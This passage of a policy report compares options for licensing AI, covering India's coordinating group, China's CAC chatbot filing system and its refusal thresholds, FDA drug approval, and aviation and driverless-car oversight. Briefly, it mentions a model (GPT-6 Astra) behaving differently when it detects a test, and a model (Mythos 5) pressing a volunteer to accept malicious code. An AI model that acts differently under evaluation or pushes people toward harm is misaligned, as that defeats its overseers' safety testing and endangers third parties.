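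The committee also had a practical reason to prefer coordination. As the film industry group Creative First summarised it, AI affects nearly every ministry, India's regulators have limited capacity, and none of them specialises in emerging technology. Supporters of a dedicated agency could use the same facts to argue for one. Rather than a new agency, the committee proposed a permanent AI Governance Group drawn from the ministries and regulators, which Sharma (2025), in *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled*, described as a new apex body for steering policy. A committee of experts would advise the group, and India's AI Safety Institute would supply research and tests.

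Tech Policy Press' *India’s new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing* points out a weakness in this reasoning. If existing laws are adequate and the problem is slow and unpredictable enforcement, the remedy should be better enforcement, and the guidelines offer little on that. A coordinating group can stop two ministries from issuing contradictory rules, but it cannot give either one more inspectors or make courts decide faster.

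India's binding measures since then have come from the technology ministry, under a law from 2000. In January 2026 the ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, and warned that the company could lose its protection from liability for users' posts. In February it issued rules that require labels on realistic AI-generated media and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order. The ministry had published a draft of the labelling rules two weeks before the guidelines, so the new governance group deserves little credit for them. Neither the group nor the AI Safety Institute can issue binding orders to developers. The institute is a network of universities and research centres that works on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias.

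This record supports the committee's view that India can act without a new agency, at least on harms that spread through social media. The ministry has leverage over platforms because they need legal protection. It would have much less leverage over a frontier developer whose model caused harm in another way, such as through a cyberattack.

### How China's filing system works

China relies on existing bodies too, but it requires approval before a chatbot is released to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which dates from 2014, polices what people may publish online. In 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law that included a new national AI office. The government did not adopt the idea, and by 2025 it had dropped a general AI law from its annual legislative plan. The CAC already had offices in every province and staff used to checking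 content, so ministers could extend its work to AI by regulation.

Foreign commentators often confuse two procedures run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The first, in force since March 2022, requires companies to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion, such as those that select videos or news. A company files within ten working days after launch, so the filing gives officials information about a service that is already running. It describes what the algorithm does and how the company assessed its risks. Officials have thirty working days to register a complete application.

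The other procedure applies to chatbots and other generative AI services that could influence public opinion, under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023. The Chinese term means "filing for the record", but a company cannot lawfully open its service to the public until the filing succeeds.

1. The company tests its own model against a national standard. It samples at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and must find at least 96 percent acceptable. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable.
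2. The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with its test questions, its terms of service, its rules for the workers who label data, and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves. They often send the application back for changes.
4. The provincial office forwards the application to the national CAC, which reviews it and may test the model again.
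5. The CAC publishes the name of the service and a filing number, which the company must display to users.

A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

The standard also limits excessive caution. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, but no more than 5 percent of a set it should, so a developer cannot pass by building a chatbot that declines to discuss anything political. The CAC sets numerical limits on both improper answers and unnecessary refusals, which few Western proposals for AI licensing do.

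The CAC announced that companies had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024 and 611 by the start of November 2025. Lawyers who handle applications usually tell clients to expect three to six months. The second figure grew by about 30 a month, so the number of eventually successful applications under review at any moment was somewhere between

30 × 3 = 90 and 30 × 6 = 180.

An American agency reviewing 30 models a year for 90 days each would have seven or eight under review at any one time. China runs pre-approval on a far larger scale than the system David Sacks warned about at Chapel Hill, and its best developers have stayed within months of the frontier.

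### What other governments could copy

China's experience shows that pre-approval need not halt AI development, but its system is easier to run than a safety licence would be. Developers do most of the testing. Officials mainly check whether answers are acceptable, which takes far less time than finding out whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. A filing also seems to cover a service rather than each version of its model, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have put new versions online without waiting months each time.

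The rules also exempt research, internal use, and services offered only abroad. Chinese developers can keep improving a model while officials review the public product. The system would therefore miss accidents that happen before launch, such as the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

There is also little evidence that the filings protect models against misuse. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with nearly all the malicious requests. CAISI tested downloaded copies without the filters that DeepSeek can add to its own service, so the evaluation did not directly test what the CAC approved. The result still suggests that DeepSeek could pass the review without building strong protections into the model itself.

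China's national guidelines define severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, which urged Australia to do the same. This part of China's approach may be easier to borrow, because a government can adopt a severity scale without adopting China's rules on speech.

Those rules are central to the filing system. The 2023 regulation requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the standard lists violations of those values first among its 31 risks. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models on politically sensitive subjects, including President Xi Jinping. Approval can also be withheld for other reasons. In June 2025 the same newspaper reported that the CAC had delayed AI features that Apple and Alibaba were preparing for iPhones in China, which people familiar with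 the matter blamed on the trade dispute with Washington.

A democratic government could not easily copy China's political tests. American courts would probably treat a licence that depended on a chatbot's opinions as a violation of free speech, and a developer refused a licence could sue, which is hardly realistic against the CAC. A regulator could base a licence on a model's ability to design a pathogen without judging the model's politics. But elected leaders can also be tempted to impose political tests. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were free of what he called ideological bias. These purchasing conditions restrict developers much less than a licence would, but an official with power over releases might seek similar conditions for all developers.

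The most important protection is a narrow, published test that courts can apply. The CAC publishes much of its standard, including the pass marks, while the American framework of August 2026 is secret, so in that respect Chinese developers know more than American ones about what they must do. But "core socialist values" is so vague that the published numbers do little to restrain an official who wants to refuse approval. Officials could interpret "national security risk" just as broadly if a law did not define it.

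### Shared reasons and local ones

All four countries had existing laws and agencies they could extend, while new agencies cost money and take years to build. The governments of Canada, Australia and India also wanted investment and feared that strict rules would drive it away. Each of these three gave AI policy to a department that also promotes the technology industry and so has little reason to propose an independent regulator. When Canada's department did propose an enforcer, it placed the post within the department.

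The CAC's main task, by contrast, is managing information as part of the Communist Party's system, while other ministries promote the AI industry. Of the four governments, China gave its regulator the strongest powers, and only China's regulator was not also responsible for the industry's growth. Four cases cannot prove that this division of work caused the difference, and China's concern with political speech would probably have led to strict rules anyway.

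Other reasons are specific to one country. Canada's bill, AIDA, failed because of when the prime minister resigned. India had recently embarrassed itself by requiring permission without a procedure for granting it. Australia changed course twice in two years, first towards the view that existing law was enough and then away from it. Australian ministers can now cite the breach as a concrete failure, which Canadian ministers didn't have while AIDA was in committee, but they still have to pass a bill while people remember it.

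## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

China has required approval of public chatbots only since 2023, but the FDA has vetted new drugs before sale since 1938, and researchers have measured the effects for half a century. Both sides of the AI licensing debate cite the agency. David Sacks used it at Chapel Hill as a warning about delay, while *Certified Safe* (2024) urges serious consideration of a similar approval system for frontier AI and lists preparations that should come first.

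### The path to approval

A new drug goes through six stages in the United States.

1. Laboratory tests. The company studies the substance in the laboratory and in animals.
2. Permission for human trials. The company sends the FDA its results and a detailed trial plan. It may start 30 days later unless the agency objects.
3. Trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands.
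4. Application. The company submits its evidence, and the FDA can turn away an incomplete application. The agency gives "priority" to drugs that promise a significant advance and treats the rest as "standard".
5. Review. FDA staff weigh the drug's risks and benefits for the intended patients. They approve it or send a letter listing the problems, which the company can answer in another round.
6. Monitoring. The company reports serious side effects after the drug goes on sale, and the FDA can require warnings or withdraw its approval.

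No useful drug is free of risk. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditing office, explains that the FDA considers a drug safe if its risks are reasonable given the expected benefit. Research and trials usually take far longer than the FDA's review. If an AI law required comparable evidence, testing could delay a model's release more than the government's review of the results would.

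### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The original system was much looser. Under the 1938 law, a company had to show that its drug was safe but not that it worked, and it could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Hardly anyone supervised experiments on people.

In 1960 the company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. By 1962 Americans had learned that thousands of children abroad had been born with missing or shortened limbs after their mothers took the drug during pregnancy.

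The approval requirement had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but Merrell had still distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors as an experimental drug. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), about 20,000 patients took it, including 624 whom doctors reported as pregnant. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers got the drug from American sources, and the FDA links 17 American births to thalidomide in total. A licence that applied only to the release of AI models would similarly fail to cover their use before release.

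Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and misleading advertising since 1959. After the thalidomide disaster, he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both chambers passed it unanimously in October 1962. The new law ended automatic approval, gave the FDA control over human trials and required the subjects' consent. It also made companies prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, a requirement that had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

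Seidman illustrates the change with applications from the drug company Parke-Davis. A drug it introduced in 1938 needed 27 pages of evidence, and one from 1958 needed 430. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine was more than 72,000 pages long.

### Fewer new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the most influential criticism of the law in 1973. He found that companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active compound has never been on the market.

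To estimate how much of the fall in new drugs was due to the law, Peltzman worked out how their supply had followed demand for medicine between 1948 and 1962. He used that relationship to predict the number of new drugs after 1962, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He also looked for evidence that doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs. If they had, demand for a new drug should have fallen over four years as they learned that it didn't work, but he found little decline.

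By his estimate, the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300 million to $400 million through the loss of new drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year.

The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant. The first reply is weak, because Peltzman's four-year averages rose from 39 a year in the early 1950s to 44 in 1959–62, then dropped to 17. The second depends on who decides which drugs are important, and most academic lists showed a decline.

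A more serious problem is that Peltzman blamed the law for any decline in new drugs that demand could not explain. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, safety tests had become more sophisticated, and researchers might already have found the easier drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have tested fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

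Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared drug development in the United States and Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). British companies worked with the same science and had the same fear of another disaster. Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, the team estimated that American regulation had multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

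The British figures included only two years before 1962, so the baseline is unreliable. But later figures support the estimate. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, its research productivity fell by 58 percent between 1966–70 and 1970–74, compared with 26 percent in the United States.

These studies are weaker evidence against pre-approval itself than critics of AI licensing may assume. The United States already required safety approval in the 1950s, when companies were introducing about 40 new drugs a year. Peltzman and Grabowski's team measured what happened when Congress also required proof of effectiveness, gave the FDA control over trials and ended automatic approval. An AI licence could test only for danger and leave out proof of effectiveness, since customers find out quickly whether a model is useful.

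Delay kept good drugs from patients. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared drugs on sale in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they had gained from their country's caution. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that a single suspicious official had been able to block them. Officials dismissed Peltzman's economic arguments but took Wardell's medical evidence seriously and removed some bottlenecks. Wardell told senators in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly.

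Caution had benefits too. At a Senate hearing, Peltzman named the heart drug practolol as one that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s because they had damaged patients' eyes, in some cases blinding them.

### User fees and faster reviews

Reviews still averaged about two and a half years between 1980 and 1992, according to Olson (2002). AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies complained. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made companies pay fees that the FDA could spend on reviewing drugs. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority ones within six. The 1997 renewal phased in a ten-month target for standard drugs.

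The fees helped the FDA increase its drug review staff from about 1,300 in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001. The approval times below come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), GAO's *FDA Review Times* (1996) and GAO's 2002 report.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for new drugs, by year of approval | About 32 months (1985–89) | About 21 months (1993–96) | CRS |
| Average, by year of application | 33 months (1987) | 19 months (1992) | GAO, 1996 |
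| Median for standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) | GAO, 2002 |
| Median for standard drugs with a new active ingredient | 13 months (1998) | 20 months (2001) | GAO, 2002 |

The fees did not cause all of the improvement. Approval times were already much shorter for applications submitted in 1992, and in 1993 fees paid for only 7 percent of the review budget. The last row also shows that a larger staff did not keep times down for every kind of drug. But the FDA sustained a large overall improvement while approving more new drugs, about 32 a year in 1993–96, up from 24 a year in the previous eight years.

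### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

A drug application spends part of its review waiting for someone to read it, and hiring more reviewers shortens that wait. A deadline without enough reviewers leaves staff less time to examine the application and notice any danger.

The difference is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that getting 100 new drugs to patients one month earlier saves 10,000 years of life, and that each harmful drug costs 20,000 years of life before it comes off the market. Hiring enough staff to remove a 12-month wait saves

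12 × 10,000 = 120,000 life-years,

without any extra mistakes. A deadline that cuts two months from the examination saves 2 × 10,000 = 20,000, and one extra harmful approval among the 100 drugs cancels the gain.

Withdrawals give a rough idea of how often the FDA makes such mistakes. According to GAO, safety concerns later led companies to withdraw 3.10 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before user fees and 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is one extra withdrawal for every 270 drugs approved, or about one every eight years at the mid-1990s approval rate. FDA officials said this was not a real increase.

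Within the second set of years, the withdrawal rate rose from 1.56 percent for drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34 percent for those approved in 1997–2000. The later period coincided with the tighter targets, and GAO found that reviewers then had heavier workloads and possibly less training. This is what one would expect if added staff improved reviews and tighter deadlines made them worse. But the rates represent only about two drugs in the first period and seven in the second, and some were withdrawn because doctors and patients had used them incorrectly.

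*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested the effect of deadlines more directly by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, but the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8.

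The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected numbers but stood by the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the new data, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem, or about 13 drugs. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed a larger 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter's team. They found more errors in its data and argued that it had left out obvious alternative explanations. For example, difficult applications may take longest to review. Such drugs would more often reach the deadline and would also be riskier, even if reviewers never hurried.

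The strongest evidence for the fees comes from Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of earlier access, and converted it into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years saved. To estimate the harm, they assumed that the fee law had caused every safety withdrawal since 1992 and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. On these assumptions, the estimated loss was about 56,000 life-years, which leaves a net gain of at least 84,000.

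Although the estimate of harm is presented as an extreme upper bound, it counts only drugs that companies withdrew and misses any extra harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The gains are also economic estimates, not counts of patients who lived longer. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun value the benefit of faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost in safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The lowest estimate of the benefit is only $1.4 billion more than the highest estimate of the cost.

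The case for hiring more reviewers is therefore strong. Some evidence suggests that deadlines cause harm, but it is disputed. A legislature designing an AI licence could reasonably pay for staff first and let reviewers extend a deadline when they find a specific problem.

### Industry fees and capture

User fees paid for nearly half of the FDA's drug review budget by 2001, and the share has since passed half. Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, after the agency discusses new targets with companies, patients and consumer groups. Because the FDA depends on this money, it has a reason to keep the industry satisfied.

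A company can't buy a particular approval, though. It has to pay the application fee, about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, even if the FDA rejects the drug. It also can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, whereas an AI developer overseen by private auditors could choose a more lenient one.

The fees most clearly affected how the agency spent its time. Until 2002, the law barred the FDA from using them for many of the activities involved in monitoring drugs already on sale. To collect the fees, the agency also had to maintain its own spending on reviews, so food and medical devices received a smaller share of its budget. The 2002 renewal relaxed the restriction, and the FDA planned to spend about $71 million in fees on monitoring over five years. An AI law could avoid this mistake by letting fees pay for accident investigations from the start.

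Close cooperation between a regulator and a company can be a problem no matter who funds the regulator. In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted against relying on the one favourable trial and the eleventh was uncertain. Congressional investigators later found the approval process "rife with irregularities", including unusually close work between agency staff and Biogen. Patient groups had also campaigned for the drug, so industry influence was not the only pressure on the agency.

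An AI regulator funded by fees would depend on far fewer companies than the FDA does. If five developers paid equal shares and one failed, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income.

### AI medical devices

The FDA has regulated AI in medical devices for years. *Certified Safe* cites the agency's May 2024 count of more than 800 AI-enabled devices, and by mid-2025 the count had passed 1,200. Most of these devices help doctors interpret medical images.

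Hardly any of these devices went through a process like drug approval. More than 95 percent took the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can use the De Novo route, and later products can claim equivalence to them. Only the riskiest devices normally need full premarket approval.

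Approving a product because it is equivalent to an earlier one saves time, but small differences can accumulate when each product is compared with the one before. If a regulator asked only whether a frontier model was about as safe as its predecessor, risk could rise a little with every release.

Software also changes after it goes on sale, and a company normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application, describing future changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks. For example, the maker of stroke-detection software might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner and set the accuracy that the new version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change without applying again.

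Quick authorisation has meant somewhat less evidence. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them. Only 22 of the 521 had been through a randomised trial.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 of which had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43 percent of these recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. A recall can mean a software correction rather than a dangerous product, and the figures do not show how many patients were hurt. Still, the number of early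 recalls suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults.

### How far the comparison with frontier models holds

Carpenter, who led the research on deadlines, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier models, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are hard to anticipate. They thought better testing methods could make approval more practical.

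A drug trial tests whether a particular dose helps patients with a particular disease, judged by an outcome that researchers chose in advance, whereas people use a frontier model for many different tasks. Medical device law also depends on the maker's intended use, so a company can sell a general chatbot without FDA clearance even though many customers ask it about their symptoms. When FDA advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such device.

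A regulator could narrow the question by testing for a few dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Testers can run software far more often than doctors can try a drug. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no side effects therefore rules out only side effects more common than about one in 1,000. At that failure rate, a model that performs ten million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times daily. A million automated tests without a failure would lower the limit to about 30 failures a day.

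That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A pill's chemistry is the same in a trial as outside it, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Britain's AI Security Institute encountered this problem with GPT-6 Astra.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who gets hurt. A patient who accepts the risk of a side effect usually hopes to benefit from the drug, and a doctor helps with the decision. The volunteer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code hadn't agreed to the risk and had nothing to gain from it. This strengthens the case for regulation, because a model's mistakes can harm people other than its developer and users. It also makes the FDA's method harder to copy, since the agency mainly compares risks and benefits for the same group of patients. The painkiller OxyContin, which the FDA approved in 1995, showed the limits of that method. Its trials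 could measure pain relief in patients who took the tablets as directed, but not what would happen when other people crushed and snorted them.

The biggest practical difference between drugs and AI models is their release cycles. A successful drug can sell under patent for a decade or more, so a ten-month review takes up little of its commercial life. At the pace Sacks described, an AI developer would release five newer models in those ten months. The FDA can move faster in an emergency. In December 2020 it authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the application, and *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of the costs of drug regulation, found that accelerated vaccine approval that year had unprecedented net benefits. But the reviewers had results from a trial with more than 40,000 participants and were judging one product for one purpose.

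Plans like those for medical devices could spare AI developers a new review for routine updates, such as a faster version of an approved model that passes the same safety tests. They would be much less useful for a major new model, because neither the developer nor the regulator could list its abilities in advance.

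## Regulators of aircraft, driverless cars and nuclear reactors

FDA staff decide for themselves whether a new drug may go on sale. The three US agencies that oversee aircraft, driverless cars and nuclear reactors use other methods, and critics accuse each of failing in a different way.

| Agency | Approval before use? | Who does most of the checking | Failure that critics cite |
|---|---|---|---|
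| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Yes, for every design | The manufacturer's employees, acting for the agency | Approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a lethal flaw |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | No, unless a car needs an exemption from the standards | The manufacturer | Acts only after crashes, and slowly |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Yes, for every reactor | The agency's staff | Reviews so long and costly that few companies build |

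### Certifying an aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. To get a design approved, the manufacturer agrees with the agency on which rules apply, then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. A company that changes an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate and may keep some parts of the aircraft under older rules.

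Flying became very safe under this system. In August 2018 the FAA announced that US airline deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen 95 percent in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on more than ten million flights a year, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). This period of few deaths ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

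It is hard to say how much regulation has improved airline safety. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. This 39-fold improvement occurred under many different regulators, though many of them borrowed American rules. Jet engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. After an airliner flew into a Virginia hillside in 1974, the FAA required a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and such crashes became much rarer. But a private company had invented the device, and some airlines had already installed it.

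Aviation, unlike AI, also has institutions for learning from mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the FAA and publishes the causes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. These protections are one way to resolve the conflict between encouraging disclosure and prosecuting violations, which Australia faces in designing its AI regulator.

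### How the 737 MAX won approval

Boeing developed the MAX, the twelfth derivative of a design the FAA first certified in 1967, to compete with a new Airbus model. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software acted on readings from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, which gave it a reason to play down anything new.

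The FAA can legally delegate certification work to qualified people in industry, and has done so for more than 50 years. Under a programme that began in 2005, a unit of employees on Boeing's payroll represented the agency. The FAA intended to hand over routine work and keep new or safety-critical designs for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent.

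The House committee traced what happened to information about MCAS and a related warning.

| When | What Boeing's staff knew or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Four of the FAA's delegates at Boeing knew, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency |
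| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, since a new function might mean more certification and training | A delegate agreed to the plan |
| 2015 | A delegate asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor |
| March 2016 | Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail at low speed | Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change |
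| 2017–18 | Boeing learned that a warning of disagreement between sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | It went on delivering them without telling the FAA or pilots |

Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. Boeing had evidence that its test pilot needed more than twice as long, but no rule required it to share the result.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made the MCAS software push the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the symptoms but didn't name the software. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. On 10 March 2019, the same fault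 brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash, but did so only three days after the second, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

### What the inquiries found

The committee's Democratic staff blamed cost and schedule pressure, bad design assumptions, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest among the delegates, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure". FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another aircraft, which the report called regulatory capture.

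Other inquiries support much of that account. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's delegation system did not make the delegates independent enough. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

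The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Capture is therefore only part of the explanation, because an honest and independent official who did not know about the simulator test or the 2016 redesign could have approved the same aircraft.

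### What the evidence says about delegation

In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA a role in choosing delegates, and banned interference with delegates' work. The agency had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because the factory had left out four bolts, even though FAA inspectors had taken over issuing the certificates from Boeing more than four years earlier. The agency responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

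From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks, creating a rough experiment. The FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing. The result is encouraging for delegation, but Boeing knew that the agency was comparing the two sets of weeks. An airworthiness certificate is also only a final check that an aircraft matches an approved design, so the result does not show whether a company can be trusted to judge its own new designs.

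The FAA kept more of that harder work when it reviewed the smaller MAX 7. When it approved the aircraft in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that its staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other novel or safety-critical areas. The process took almost a decade. CAPA's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) reports that the agency required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. A fault in the anti-ice system could have made parts of an engine's housing overheat and break away, so at least some of the delay made the aircraft safer.

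Routine checks are therefore the best ones to delegate. An AI regulator could let developers test minor updates, but it should examine major new abilities itself. It needs a way to find out about them, because a developer has an incentive to describe a new ability as an extension of an old one. Even outside auditors would make the same mistakes if developers could withhold bad test results from them.

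None of this shows that delegation made flying more dangerous overall. Accident rates fell for decades while the FAA relied on delegation, and nobody knows how an agency that did all the work itself would have performed.

### Carmakers certify themselves

A European carmaker needs official approval before it sells a new model, while an American carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards. NHTSA tests a sample, investigates defects and orders recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether a computer can drive. Federal law allows a company to put a driverless car with ordinary controls on the road without prior approval, though some states require a permit.

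This makes NHTSA the closest test of what happens when an existing regulator has to oversee an AI product. It began in June 2021 by ordering more than 100 companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of impact. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. Because NHTSA used its existing power to demand information, it needed no new law or lengthy rule-making and could revise the order within weeks, as its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) shows. No US agency has used a similar power to collect incident reports from all frontier AI developers.

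The agency loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report some minor ones. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The five-day limit is still much shorter than California's 15-day limit for most AI incidents.

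NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. The reports also don't give the distance each fleet has driven, so they can't show a crash rate by themselves. Combined with mileage data, they can be used to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Researchers at Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, did this for 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. Waymo has an interest in that result, but other researchers can check the crash reports behind it. If the finding is right, a long approval process would have led to more deaths.

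### Cruise and Tesla

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, although its staff knew about it by the next morning.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports, and Cruise later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Losing the state permits did Cruise far more damage than the fines, and California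 could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

NHTSA's largest driver-assistance case moved slowly. The agency began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. Tesla recalled about two million cars 28 months after the investigation began and sent them a software update meant to keep drivers alert. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. In April 2024 it opened another investigation into whether the update worked, after 20 crashes in updated cars.

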